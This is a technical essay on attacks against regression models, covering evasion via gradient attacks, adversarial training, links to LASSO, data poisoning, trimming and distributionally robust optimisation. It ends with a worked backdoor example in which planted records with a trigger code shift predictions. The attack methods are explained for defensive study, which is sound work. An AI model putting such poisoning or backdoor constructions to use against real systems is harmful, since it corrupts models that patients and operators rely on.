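Suppose a model with two scaled features predicts a dose of 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 4 mg. For a patient at (0.5, 0.25), it predicts 4.5 mg. The correct dose is 5 mg, so the residual is 0.5 and the squared loss is 0.25. The attacker has a budget of 0.1.

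With the ℓ₂ norm, ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the attacker can move the prediction by up to 0.5 mg. The best change, (−0.06, 0.08), has length 0.1. It lowers the prediction to 3 × 0.44 − 4 × 0.33 + 4 = 4.0 mg and raises the squared loss to 1. With the ℓ∞ norm, ‖w‖₁ = 3 + 4 = 7. The best change, (−0.1, 0.1), lowers the prediction to 3.8 mg and raises the squared loss to 1.2² = 1.44.

The gap between ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ widens with the number of features. If a model has 100 standardised features with weights of 0.1 each, ‖w‖₁ is 10 and ‖w‖₂ is 1. An attacker who nudges every feature by a tenth of a standard deviation moves the prediction by 1. Random nudges of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by 0.1. A model can therefore be barely affected by random measurement error and still be easy to attack.

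In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the features at a given input plays the role that the constant weights play in a linear model. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and shifts each feature by δ in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in the ℓ∞ solution above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the input back within the budget if it has left it. Neither method is guaranteed to find the most damaging change, so the measured damage is a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

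### Adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a model to minimise its loss under the worst allowed change to each training input. For a neural network this means running an attack such as PGD again and again during training. For linear regression, the formula above replaces the attack, and the analyst simply minimises the average of (|rᵢ| + δ‖w‖∗)² over the training records. This function is convex, so software can find its minimum reliably. Expanding the square gives

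MSE + 2δ‖w‖∗ × MAE + δ²‖w‖∗²

where MAE is the mean absolute residual. Like ridge regression and LASSO, adversarial training penalises large weights, but part of its penalty is multiplied by the size of the residuals.

The five points on y = x show what this does. With one feature, every norm gives ‖w‖∗ = |w|. By symmetry the best line passes through (2,2), and for a slope of 1 − u the objective is

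2u² + 2.4δu(1 − u) + δ²(1 − u)²

For any δ up to 1.2, the minimum is at u = 0, so adversarial training returns y = x exactly. At δ = 1.5 the slope is 0.31, and from δ = 5/3 onwards it is zero. Ridge and LASSO reduce the slope at any penalty above zero. Adversarial training does not do so at small δ because reducing the slope makes the residuals nonzero, and the middle term then adds more to the loss than the smaller weight removes. Real data contain noise, so the residuals are already nonzero and the weights generally shrink at any δ.

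A linear model with more features than records can fit even noisy training data exactly, and many sets of weights do so. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that for every attack budget δ up to a threshold, adversarial training picks the exact fit with the smallest dual norm ‖w‖∗. Ridge and LASSO only approach such a fit as their penalty goes to zero. Adversarial training with a budget below this threshold therefore still fits all the noise in the training data.

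The threshold can be computed from the data, and a large threshold is better for the defender. On new inputs, an attack raises the root-mean-square error by at most the attack's budget divided by the threshold, times the worst-case training error at the threshold. This bound holds only when the analyst and the attacker use the same norm. If the analyst picks the exact fit with the smallest ℓ₂ norm and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget, the corresponding bound grows with the square root of the number of features.

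### The link to LASSO

Before anyone derived these formulas, *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that LASSO also solves a worst-case problem. In that problem, an adversary alters the training data, with a separate limit on the changes to each feature. For example, he can change the patients' recorded weights as long as the root-mean-square change over all N patients is at most δ. The same limit applies separately to every other feature.

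Changing the column of feature j by a vector z_j changes the residuals by −w_j z_j. In root-mean-square terms that is at most δ|w_j|, and over all features at most δ‖w‖₁. The adversary reaches this limit by making every column's change proportional to the residuals, with the sign that enlarges them. The worst root-mean-square error is therefore

RMSE + δ‖w‖₁

where RMSE is the square root of the MSE. A method called square-root LASSO minimises exactly this expression. Ordinary LASSO minimises MSE + λ‖w‖₁ instead, and a theorem by Xu and colleagues, which the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) restates, connects the two. For every positive penalty in one problem there is a penalty in the other that gives the same solutions.

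Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, explain how adversarial training fits into this scheme. It gives each patient a separate budget, whereas square-root LASSO gives one to each feature. An adversary with a budget per feature can concentrate his changes on the patients with the largest residuals. Squaring the square-root LASSO objective shows how little this matters:

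MSE + 2δ‖w‖₁ × RMSE + δ²‖w‖₁²

For an ℓ∞ budget, the method differs from adversarial training only in using RMSE instead of MAE. When the residuals are normally distributed, MAE is about 80% of RMSE, so the two methods penalise the weights almost equally.

This explains what Ribeiro and colleagues saw in a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients, in which ten measurements predict how far the disease has progressed a year later. As the budget grew, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training followed almost the same paths as LASSO's, and several became exactly zero. The weights from ℓ₂ adversarial training behaved like those from ridge regression, except that they all dropped to zero at a budget of about 0.3, while ridge's only shrank gradually toward zero.

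The best LASSO penalty depends on how noisy the responses are, which the analyst rarely knows. In square-root LASSO and ℓ∞ adversarial training, the penalty grows automatically with the residuals. Ribeiro and colleagues prove error bounds for ℓ∞ adversarial training that don't require knowing the noise level.

The equivalence becomes exact if the analyst minimises absolute instead of squared residuals. The worst-case average is then MAE + δ‖w‖∗, which is LAD with an ordinary penalty. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) covers this case and also derives the elastic net from an adversarial formulation.

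*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* concludes that a robust solution offers "strong guarantees in uncertain or noisy environments". For LASSO, the guarantee covers only perturbations within a budget δ, which corresponds to the penalty λ through a conversion that depends on the data. An analyst who picks λ by cross-validation is minimising error on unaltered inputs, so the resulting budget may be far smaller than the attacker's.

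### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Shrinking the weights limits what an attacker can do, but it also biases the predictions for everybody else. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate the cost for independent features that follow standard bell curves. If w₀ holds the true weights and σ is the noise level, the ordinary MSE on new data is

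E = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖₂²

The residuals then follow a bell curve with standard deviation √E, whose average size is √(2/π) √E, or about 0.80√E. Averaging the worst-case formula over all patients gives the MSE under ℓ₂ attack:

E + 1.60 δ‖w‖₂ √E + δ²‖w‖₂²

Suppose w₀ has length 1, σ is 1 and the attacker's budget is 0.5. A model with the true weights has an ordinary MSE of 1 on unaltered inputs and a worst-case MSE of 2.05 under attack. Shrinking every weight to about 52% of its true value minimizes the worst-case MSE, lowering it by 14% to 1.76, but raises the ordinary MSE by 23% to 1.23. Javanmard and colleagues prove that the best compromises between the two errors all multiply the true weights by a common factor, and that no algorithm can beat them even with unlimited data.

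The trade-off depends on the correct response staying fixed when the attacker falsifies records. If the correct response changes with the input, an attack changes the model's error by (w₀ − w)ᵀv, and the worst-case formula contains ‖w − w₀‖∗ instead of ‖w‖∗. The true weights w₀ then minimise both kinds of error, and shrinking them increases both.

No model can avoid all error when records are falsified. An attacker who can change a recorded weight by up to 2 kg can make a 70 kg patient and a 74 kg patient both appear to weigh 72 kg. The patients need 3.5 mg and 3.7 mg, but the model has to give them the same dose, so it is wrong by at least 0.1 mg for one of them.

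Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, extend this reasoning to free-form curves. For the largest error anywhere on the curve, they find that the best achievable rate is the sum of two terms. The first is the usual rate without an attacker, which shrinks as data accumulate. The second is the most that the true curve's value can change when the attacker shifts an input within its budget, and more data cannot reduce it. An analyst can reach this rate by starting from a curve estimate that is optimal without an attacker. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) obtains the same two-part result for average errors and a wider range of attacks. When the attack is small, the standard amount of smoothing remains optimal.

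With limited data, adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues studied the case where the numbers of records and features grow in proportion. When there were fewer records than features, adversarial training gave a lower ordinary error than normal training, for the same reason that ridge regression does, but it raised the error when records were plentiful. As the ratio of records to features grew, adversarial training's combination of ordinary and worst-case error approached the best possible one.

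### Early stopping

An analyst may also get some robustness without designing for it. Much software fits models by gradient descent, which starts with all weights at zero and moves them step by step towards the best fit. Stopping early leaves the weights smaller than those of the best fit, much as a ridge penalty does.

In *Robust Linear Regression: Gradient-descent, Early-stopping, and Beyond*, Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) analyze this accidental protection, assuming unlimited data and normally distributed features. Against ℓ₂ attacks, stopping gradient descent at the right moment keeps the worst-case error to at most 1.6862 times the lowest that any linear model can achieve, and the error equals the lowest when the features are uncorrelated with equal variance. Running gradient descent to the end can be arbitrarily worse when the attack budget is large. When the budget is small, the true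 weights are optimal. They were never optimal in the calculation by Javanmard and colleagues, and the results differ because Scetbon and Dohmatob leave noise out of the error.

The protection fails when some features are easier to falsify than others. In one example, two uncorrelated features have true weights of 0.1 and 1. The attacker can change the minor feature by up to 10 and the major one by up to 0.1 (or a mixture of the two, along an ellipse). Dropping the minor feature and keeping the other gives a worst-case error of about 0.04. Gradient descent increases both weights in proportion, so stopping it early can't remove one and keep the other, and its lowest worst-case error is about 0.91. Scetbon and Dohmatob construct a family of such examples in which the ratio between the two errors grows without limit.

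For attacks of this kind, rescaling the features according to how cheaply the attacker can change them restores the factor of 1.6862. They also propose an estimator for any norm. It first estimates the true weights and the features' covariance, and then minimises

(ordinary RMSE + δ‖w‖∗)²

which has the same form as the squared objective of square-root LASSO. With unlimited data its worst-case error is within a factor of 1.1124 of the best possible. The factor is so close to 1 because replacing the mean absolute residual by the RMSE changes the worst-case formula by at most 11% for bell-curve residuals.

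A clinic could apply the same idea. Patients can easily misreport their weight, but the clinic measures their blood values itself. If feature j can change by at most δ_j, the prediction can change by at most the sum of δ_j|w_j|. The clinic can penalise that sum instead of treating all features alike.

### Experiments on nonlinear models, 2018 to 2023

Nguyen and Raff attacked small neural networks on five public tabular datasets. The attacker knew the model and could shift every normalised feature by up to 0.1. On Boston house prices, ten steps of PGD raised the MSE of an undefended network from 14.7 to 48.9, which means the typical error rose from about $3,800 to $7,000. With their allowance-based defence, the MSE was 25.0 under attack and practically unchanged, at 14.8, without one.

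Results on the other datasets were more mixed. For the position of a CT image along the body, the defence cut the MSE under attack from 522 to 321 but raised the ordinary MSE from 94 to 145. For wear in a ship's gas turbine, the attack multiplied the MSE by about 95, and the defence hardly helped. Nguyen and Raff highlight a sevenfold improvement on numbers of murders in US communities, where the defence cut the MSE under attack from 2,010 to 287. This improvement came from a better ordinary fit, since the MSE without an attack also fell, from 1,840 to 252. The attack raised the undefended network's MSE by 9% and the defended network's by 14%.

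They also replaced the squared loss with a smooth version of the Huber loss. This lowered the error under attack on four of the six tasks, though the error on house prices fell only to 43.6.

Meng and colleagues attacked models that read brain signals from an electroencephalogram (EEG). The models estimated how drowsy 15 volunteers were in a driving experiment and, in a second task, the reaction times of 17 volunteers. They tested ridge regression and a neural network with two hidden layers, and counted an attack as successful if it raised the output by at least 0.2. Their two attack methods succeeded in about 99 to 100% of cases, while random noise of similar size never did. The altered signals looked the same as the originals. Signals altered to attack one model also worked on the other, so an attacker may not need to know which model is in use.

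The success rate is less informative than it looks. One of the two methods has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that reaches the target, and such a change always exists for a linear model with any nonzero weight. The tolerance of 0.2 is also close to the models' normal error. Their RMSE for people who were not in the training data was between 0.21 and 0.24 before the attack, and the smallest-change attack raised it to between 0.28 and 0.34. All the reported attacks also increased the output, but Meng and colleagues point out that the danger on the road comes from making a drowsy driver appear alert.

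Machiraju and Balasubramanian studied models that predict a steering angle from a camera image. They trained an image generator to add fog to sunny scenes. An extra term in the generator's loss rewarded fog that changed the predicted angle by at least 0.5 radians, or about 30 degrees. The resulting images changed the predictions of two steering models by 1.81 and 1.88 radians on average, more than 100 degrees. After the models were trained on foggy images from the same generator, their predictions changed by only 0.17 and 0.20 radians.

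This is an example of the tolerance definition with no limit on the input, so the result depends on the claim that a human would steer the same way in the fog. That is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Ten people judged whether the fog looked real, and slightly under half of their answers were favourable. The paper also tests the retrained models only on fog designed to fool the original models, whereas an attacker would design new fog for the retrained ones.

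Heinrich and colleagues compared two systems for forecasting wind power. One is a recurrent network (LSTM) that predicts the output of a single wind farm from its recent output and eight hourly wind-speed forecasts. The other is a convolutional network (CNN) that predicts the output of all Germany from weather maps, using five maps of 100 by 85 wind speeds for each prediction. The attacker could change every wind speed by up to about 0.5 m/s. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity:

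| Model | Training | No attack | Random noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single farms (LSTM) | Ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Single farms (LSTM) | Adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |
| Germany (CNN) | Ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Germany (CNN) | Adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |

If the wind really changed, the correct response would change too, and Heinrich and colleagues put an upper limit on that change. On the power curve of a common turbine, a 0.5 m/s change in wind speed never alters the output by more than 10% of capacity. So even if the real wind had matched the falsified maps, the CNN's forecasts would still have been wrong by roughly 36% of capacity. The LSTM's error rose by only 2.4 points, and a sound model's error might rise as much. To make the LSTM produce a forecast they had chosen, they had to change the wind speeds by about 10 m/s, and the falsified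 speeds then had much the same shape as that forecast.

The number of inputs probably explains much of the difference. Each CNN prediction depends on 42,500 wind speeds, so an attacker can combine the effects of many tiny changes, as in the linear case with an ℓ∞ budget. But the attacker would need to control the whole weather feed.

The study's score for targeted attacks runs from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). It combines how much the attack increases the model's error with how much closer it moves the forecast to the attacker's target. The ordinary CNN scored 0.01 or less for all four targets, including an unrealistic zigzag useful only as a test, so an attacker could dictate almost any forecast. After adversarial training, the CNN scored above 0.46 against every targeted and semi-targeted attack, although the training had used only untargeted ones.

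The score measures growth in error relative to the error without an attack, so it favors inaccurate models. An increase of 2.4 points is 19% for the LSTM but would be 46% for the CNN. In absolute terms, the adversarially trained CNN had about 40% less error under attack than the LSTM had without one, though forecasting a whole country is easier than forecasting a single farm. Adversarial training raised the CNN's error without an attack from 5.24 to 6.22, or by 19%, so a grid operator would get less accurate forecasts every day, even if no one attacked the model.

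## Whether protection against one attack protects against the other

In a linear model, adversarial training and trimming the training data each sometimes help against the attack they weren't designed for and sometimes make it worse, depending on whether the poison enlarges or shrinks the model's weights. A clinic that has adversarially trained its dosing model is prepared for patients who misreport their body weight, but it can't assume that the same training will limit the harm from false records in next year's training data. Nor can it assume that trimming the training data will make the model harder to fool after deployment.

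### Distances that match the two budgets

A poisoner typically makes large changes to a few training records before the model is fitted, and the poisoning rate ε limits how many. An evader may change every input after the fit, but only slightly, and the perturbation budget δ limits how much. Each limit corresponds to a different distance used in statistics.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For two datasets of the same size with no repeated records, it is the share of records one must replace to turn one dataset into the other. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one into the other. (This is the version of order 1. The version of order p averages the p-th powers of the distances and takes the p-th root.)

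| Change to the five points on y = x | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| (4,4) becomes (4,0) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (4,4) becomes (4,−796) | 0.2 | 160 |
| Every point moves 0.1 to the right | 1 | 0.1 |

Measured by total variation, a tiny shift of every record is as large a change as replacing all the data. An attacker can make the Wasserstein distance arbitrarily large by moving a single record far enough. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, therefore associate total variation with gross errors and the Wasserstein distance with small ones such as rounding.

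A Wasserstein limit of order 1 does not match evasion exactly, because it restricts the average movement across inputs, and an attacker could concentrate all the allowed movement on one patient. Any attack that moves each input by at most δ also stays within a Wasserstein distance of δ, so protection against all changes within that distance covers such attacks. Neither limit depends on when the change happens, and Blanchet and colleagues cite work on small shifts to every training record.

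### Assuming the best or the worst

Blanchet and colleagues argue that the order of moves calls for opposite strategies. An analyst who expects the data to change after deployment has to commit to her parameters first. She therefore prepares for the worst:

minimise over θ the maximum over Q in B of the average loss of θ on Q

The set B contains the distributions that the deployed data might follow, usually all those within some distance of the training data. Researchers call this min-max approach distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

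An analyst with contaminated training data moves second. The attacker has already acted, so she can try to undo the damage. She considers a set R of datasets that could have existed before the contamination, and looks for the parameters and the dataset that fit each other best:

minimise over θ the minimum over Q in R of the average loss of θ on Q

Trimming is a min-min method, in which R contains every dataset that results from deleting p of the N records. Alternating trimming performs the two minimisations in turn. It deletes the p records with the largest residuals, which is the best deletion for the current line, and then fits a new line to the rest by OLS, which is the best line for that deletion. Adversarial training is a min-max method, in which B contains every dataset that results from moving each input by at most δ.

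The two strategies can give different answers from the same set of candidates. Suppose an attacker adds (4,0) to the five clean points, and the candidates are the six datasets that each leave out one point. The min-min analyst leaves out the worst-fitting point and finds y = x, with zero loss. The min-max analyst must assume that the missing point is the one her line fits best, and her solution is y = 0.5 + 0.5x, the same line that OLS fits to all six points. That line passes through (1,1), so leaving out (1,1) does not change it.

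Other classical estimators also have a min-min form. Blanchet and colleagues cite results by Jiang and Xie that cover LAD and least median of squares. For LAD, the analyst chooses a positive weight ωᵢ for each record i, subject to the sum of 1/ωᵢ being N². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted sum of squares Σωᵢrᵢ² is at least (Σ|rᵢ|)²/N², and weights proportional to 1/|rᵢ| reach this bound. The minimum over the weights is therefore the square of the mean absolute residual, which the LAD line minimises.

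Assuming the best is also risky, because the best-fitting candidate may not be the true dataset. In the clinic, for example, TRIM could discard the real carriers of a genetic variant and still fit the remaining records perfectly. Min-min problems are also usually non-convex, so alternating trimming can stop at a bad solution. For the simpler task of estimating a mean, Blanchet and colleagues derive an optimal error rate for a min-min method, but the rate holds only if R excludes distributions whose mean depends heavily on a small share of the data.

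### Two meanings of "robust regression"

Both strategies are called robust regression, but the term has two meanings. In Bhatia and colleagues' trimming paper, *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, a method is robust if false training records cannot move the fit far. In Xu and colleagues' *Robust Regression and Lasso*, a method is robust if the fitted model's loss stays low when the data shift slightly. Ribeiro and colleagues use the second meaning when they describe adversarial training as a form of robust regression.

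A method can be robust to one kind of attack but not the other. LASSO solves a worst-case problem, but because it squares the residuals, one sufficiently extreme response can move its fit arbitrarily far. Least median of squares tolerates almost 50% corruption but does not penalize large weights. If the clean data lie on a line with a slope of 100, it returns that slope, and an evader who changes the input by 1 changes the prediction by 100.

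The adversary in Xu and colleagues' formula chooses his alteration after seeing the weights, as an evader does, whereas a poisoner has to submit his records before the model is fitted. He is easily mistaken for a poisoner because the data he alters are the training data.

### Whether small weights protect against poisoning

The argument that evasion-robust training also resists poisoning has four steps:

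1. Evasion-robust training keeps the weights small.
2. Small weights make the predictions insensitive to the inputs.
3. A model that is insensitive to its inputs is also insensitive to planted training records.
4. If planted records barely move the model, it stays accurate.

For linear models, the first two steps follow from the dual-norm formula for the worst-case loss. The third step is wrong because it treats two different kinds of sensitivity as one. When a deployed input changes, the prediction changes in proportion to the weights w. When a planted response y_c changes, the OLS parameters change in proportion to S⁻¹x_c, the expression derived earlier for gradient attacks. This expression does not contain w, so a flat line can be as easy to move with false responses as a steep one. Ridge regression does make planted responses less effective, but it does so by adding a constant to the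 diagonal of S.

The fourth step fails when the poison itself shrinks the weights. The table compares the effects of (4,0), which flattens the line, and (4,8), which steepens it. MSE is measured on the five clean points, and the ridge penalty applies to the plain sum of squares, as in the earlier example.

| Method | No poison | (4,0) added | (4,8) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | Slope 1, MSE 0 | Slope 0.50, MSE 0.75 | Slope 1.50, MSE 0.75 |
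| Ridge, λ = 10 | Slope 0.50, MSE 0.50 | Slope 0.29, MSE 1.20 | Slope 0.86, MSE 0.55 |
| Adversarial training, δ = 0.5 | Slope 1, MSE 0 | Slope 0.25, MSE 1.31 | Slope 1.18, MSE 0.19 |
| Trimming one point | Slope 1, MSE 0 | Slope 1, MSE 0 | Slope 1, MSE 0 |

Adversarial training removes three quarters of the damage from the poison point (4,8), because its penalty lowers the slope while the poison raises it. With (4,0), the penalty and the poison both lower the slope, and the damage is 75% greater than with OLS. Under ridge regression, the third step holds but the fourth fails. The point (4,0) lowers the slope by 0.21 instead of 0.50, but the final model is less accurate than the poisoned OLS fit.

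The planted point (4,0) also makes the adversarial penalty stronger, because part of that penalty grows with the residuals. With this point in the data, no line fits every point, and even a budget of 0.5 shrinks the slope. Ribeiro and colleagues give a formula for the budget at which adversarial training sets every weight to zero. When the data are centred to allow for the intercept, this budget is 1.67 for the clean points and 0.83 with (4,0) added.

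Adversarial training on the poisoned data does not even protect against evasion here. If an evader can move each clean input by 0.5, the adversarially trained line has a worst-case MSE of 1.57, compared with 1.16 for the OLS line fitted to the same six points.

An attacker who knows that the analyst limits the weights would therefore try to flatten the fitted line. He may have little choice anyway. If both coordinates must stay between 0 and 4, he can add (4,0) but not (4,8), and the most damaging single points all flatten the line.

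### Experiments on protection across attacks

The best-known evidence for a shared defence comes from classifiers. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) put evasion and poisoning into one framework and use the same gradient search to construct both attacks. They tested many classifiers, including ridge regression used for classification, on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. "Transfer" here means that an attack designed against one model also works on another, so they don't test whether a defence against one kind of attack also protects against the other.

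They conclude that attacks succeed more easily when the target has large input gradients, and that reducing these gradients, for example by regularisation, may help against both evasion and availability poisoning. The relevant gradient for evasion is that of the loss with respect to the deployed input, while for poisoning it is that of the attacker's objective with respect to the planted point. A penalty may reduce both, but the ridge example shows that this doesn't guarantee a more accurate regression.

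Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a more explicit theory. He studies kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities k(x, xᵢ) between the new input and the training records. Suppose an attacker plants m nearly identical records at ζ with the false response y_t, and these records dominate the prediction at a nearby input x₀. Out of n records in total, they change that prediction by

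k(x₀, ζ) · y_t · m / (nλ + k(ζ, ζ)m)

With both similarities equal to 1 and nλ = 10, one planted record moves the prediction by 9% of y_t, ten move it by 50% and a hundred by 91%. Doubling λ lowers these figures to 5%, 33% and 83%. With a stronger penalty, the attacker therefore needs more planted records to move the prediction by the same amount, but the penalty has little effect on an attacker who can plant many copies.

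Granziol then adds a penalty on input gradients, which is closely related to adversarial training. He proves that this penalty weakens poison of this kind and always worsens the fit to the training data. He notes that for linear regression it amounts to more ridge regularization. He tested it on image classification with a backdoor, a form of poison that takes effect only when an input carries a chosen mark. Stronger gradient penalties made the backdoor less effective but always lowered accuracy on clean test images.

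*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) adapts adversarial training to false training labels. The method simulates the attack it defends against, so it is not an example of protection against evasion also working against poisoning. It also applies to classifiers, starting from support vector machines.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, provide a direct test on linear regression. They compare their method, described below, with standard Wasserstein DRO, which minimizes the worst-case expected loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data. With absolute residuals as the loss, the standard method is LAD plus a penalty on the size of the weights.

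Nietert and colleagues start with clean data that follow a linear rule exactly. In 10% of the records, they multiply the features by C and the response by −C². They then add 0.1 to every response. Apart from that shift, the corrupted records fit a rule with weights −C times the true ones. They chose this construction so that the excess error of standard Wasserstein DRO grows without limit as C increases. In the experiment with C = 8 and ten dimensions, their method had low excess error as long as the analyst assumed a corrupt share of at least the true 10%.

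The weight penalty helps little in a calculation with one feature and plenty of data. There are nine clean records for each corrupted one, and a corrupted record pulls on the slope C times as strongly as a clean one, on average. Plain LAD therefore breaks down at about C = 9. A penalty with a Wasserstein budget of 0.1 delays a complete reversal of the slope only until about C = 10.

The weight penalty in ridge regression was also clearly not enough against the 2018 attacks by Jagielski and colleagues.

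### Whether removing poison protects against evasion

Trimming can recover the clean fit, but that does not make the model hard to evade. In the running example, the point (4,0) halves the slope, so an evader can move the prediction only half as far. Trimming that point restores the slope to 1, so false inputs again have their full effect on the prediction.

The trimmed model can still have the lower loss under attack because it starts with no error. For a budget of δ, the worst-case MSE on the clean points is

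0.75 + 0.7δ + 0.25δ² for the poisoned line

δ² for the trimmed line

At δ = 1, these are 1.70 and 1. The poisoned line does better only when δ exceeds about 1.57. Neither line is worth using by then, because both have a worst-case MSE of about 2.46 at that budget, and the flat line y = 2 has an MSE of 2 whatever the evader does.

If the planted point is (4,8) instead, the poisoned slope is 1.5 and the worst-case MSE is 0.75 + 2.1δ + 2.25δ². Trimming then reduces both the ordinary error and the sensitivity to evasion. So removing poison helps against evasion when the poison has enlarged the weights, but any benefit comes from lower ordinary error when the poison has shrunk them.

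Even a perfect defence against poisoning would only recover the model an analyst would have fitted to clean data. The calculation by Javanmard and colleagues showed that this model is not generally the best one under evasion attacks.

### Trimming and adversarial training together

In a linear model, an analyst can combine the two defences by alternating between adversarial training on the kept records and trimming by residual. A record's worst-case loss is (|r| + δ‖w‖∗)², where r is its residual. Since δ‖w‖∗ is the same for every record, the records with the largest residuals also have the largest worst-case losses. With the planted point (4,0) added and δ = 0.5, the first adversarial fit leaves a residual of 2.08 at that point and 1.92 at (4,4). The analyst discards the planted point, refits and gets y = x, which has a worst-case MSE of 0.25, compared with 1.57 without trimming.

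Those residuals are close, and a larger budget reverses their order. At δ = 0.8, adversarial training makes the first line almost flat. The planted point then has a residual of 1.71 and the clean point (4,4) has one of 2.29, so the analyst discards the clean point. The next fit is the flat line y = 1.2, and further rounds don't change it. In this example she can avoid the problem by trimming with OLS first and then training adversarially on the remaining points, but neither order handles leverage points such as (10,0), which defeat alternating trimming anyway.

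Nietert and colleagues try to handle both kinds of corruption in a single problem. They build on *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021), which introduced a Wasserstein distance that ignores a share ε of the data. With ε = 0.2, moving (4,4) to (4,−796) gives a distance of zero instead of 160. Their method minimises the worst average loss over all distributions that are within a distance ρ of the observed data and have limited spread.

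Much of the method's protection comes from the limit on spread. Suppose the analyst knows that the clean points are centred at (2,2), with an average squared distance of 4 from that centre. The planted point (10,0) has a squared distance of 68. With ε = 1/6 and ρ close to zero, no permitted distribution can give that point appreciable weight, so the method returns y = x, whereas plain LAD fails. The limit cannot exclude the point (4,0), which is no further from the centre than the clean point (4,4). In that case the method still returns y = x with absolute residuals, as LAD does, but with squared residuals it returns y = 1.18 + 0.29x, which is worse than OLS.

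For a loss that changes by at most L per unit of distance, and clean data with a variance of at most 1 in every direction, Nietert and colleagues bound the excess loss by a constant times

L(ρ + √(dε))

where d is the number of dimensions, counting the response. They prove that no method can do better in general. When the loss depends on only k combinations of the variables, √(dε) improves to √(kε), and k is 1 for linear regression with a single response. Their efficient algorithm for that case assumes that the attacker adds records and does not replace them.

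This protection can require a lot of data and computation. The budget ρ must also cover the Wasserstein distance between the clean sample and the population, which in general shrinks only as n^(−1/d). In 20 dimensions, halving this distance takes about a million times as much data, although it can shrink faster for well-behaved distributions. To match the bound, the analyst must know at least roughly the size of the small shifts and either ε or the spread. The resulting optimisation problem is convex but grows with the number of records and features. The main regression experiments used at most 100 records.

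The guarantee is also for the loss on clean data. Nietert and colleagues assume that both the small shifts and the outliers are in the training set, so their bound alone does not cover poisoning followed by evasion.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, separate the training and deployment stages. An attacker first replaces a share ε of the training records, and later the deployed inputs shift by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ from the clean distribution. Their problem reduces to ordinary robust fitting when there is no shift and to standard Wasserstein DRO when there is no contamination.

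Li and colleagues object that the formulation of Nietert and colleagues applies worst-case assumptions to data that the attacker has already corrupted. They argue that as ρ goes to zero, the formulation concentrates on the worst-fitting records, as the min-max analyst did with the six candidate datasets. The squared-loss result for (4,0) supports this objection, but the formula they print omits the limit on spread that excluded (10,0).

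Their own method relies on a simplification. For LAD, the worst average loss after the shift equals

MAE + ρ‖w‖∗

where MAE is the mean absolute residual on clean data. The maximisation disappears, and the analyst only has to minimise this expression using contaminated records. The algorithm does so in small steps. Each step needs an average of the feature vectors, weighted by how strongly each record pulls on the fit. The algorithm computes that average with a robust method so that planted records cannot distort it much.

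If the features have a standard deviation of at most s in every direction, the worst-case loss of the resulting model exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times s‖w*‖₂√ε, where w* is the vector of best parameters. This bound grows with the number of features only through the length of w*. Ignoring constants, the method needs about d log d/ε records for d features, or about 6,000 when d = 20 and ε = 1%. The analyst has to supply ε, s and the length of w*.

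The guarantee covers LAD and Huber regression but not squared loss. Under a Wasserstein budget of order 1, an attacker can move a tiny share γ of the inputs by a distance of ρ/γ. The squared errors at those inputs are about ρ²/γ², so they add about ρ²/γ to the average, which grows without limit as γ shrinks. A budget of order 2 prevents this, and the worst-case squared loss becomes (RMSE + ρ‖w‖∗)². Li and colleagues print this without the outer square. Their algorithm does not apply to that expression because it is no longer a sum of one term per record. The algorithm also requires the prediction to depend on the inputs through a single weighted sum, which rules out the neural networks that Heinrich and colleagues attacked in wind forecasting.

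## Attacks that do not fit the division between training and deployment

Some attackers corrupt the examples a model learns from even though its parameters are already fixed. Others have to act both before and after the model is fitted. To classify these attacks, it helps to know which data the attacker changes, whether the parameters are already fixed when he changes them, and whether he has to act in both phases. An ordinary poisoner changes training records before the parameters are fixed, while an ordinary evader changes one input afterwards. Neither has to act in both phases.

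### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training records that give the model a hidden response to a trigger, and later adds that trigger to an input he wants the model to get wrong. A classifier with a backdoor might recognise every stop sign except those with a certain sticker on them. The attacker has to act during both training and deployment, because the sticker causes an error only if the model was trained on the planted records, which have no visible effect without it.

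In a table of numbers, the trigger can be an unusual feature value. Suppose the five clean points on y = x also have a yes-or-no code, which is 0 for all of them. The attacker plants two records with the code set to 1, one with x = 0 and a response of 5, the other with x = 4 and a response of 9. OLS then returns

y = x + 5 × code

This fits all seven points exactly, so the MSE on clean data is zero and trimming by residual cannot identify the poisoned records. But anyone who sets the code to 1 raises the prediction by 5. Two such records would have much the same effect in a dataset of any size, because no clean record has the code set to 1. Each has a leverage of at least 0.5, which would stand out among thousands of records, but genuine records from two patients with a rare condition would stand out too.

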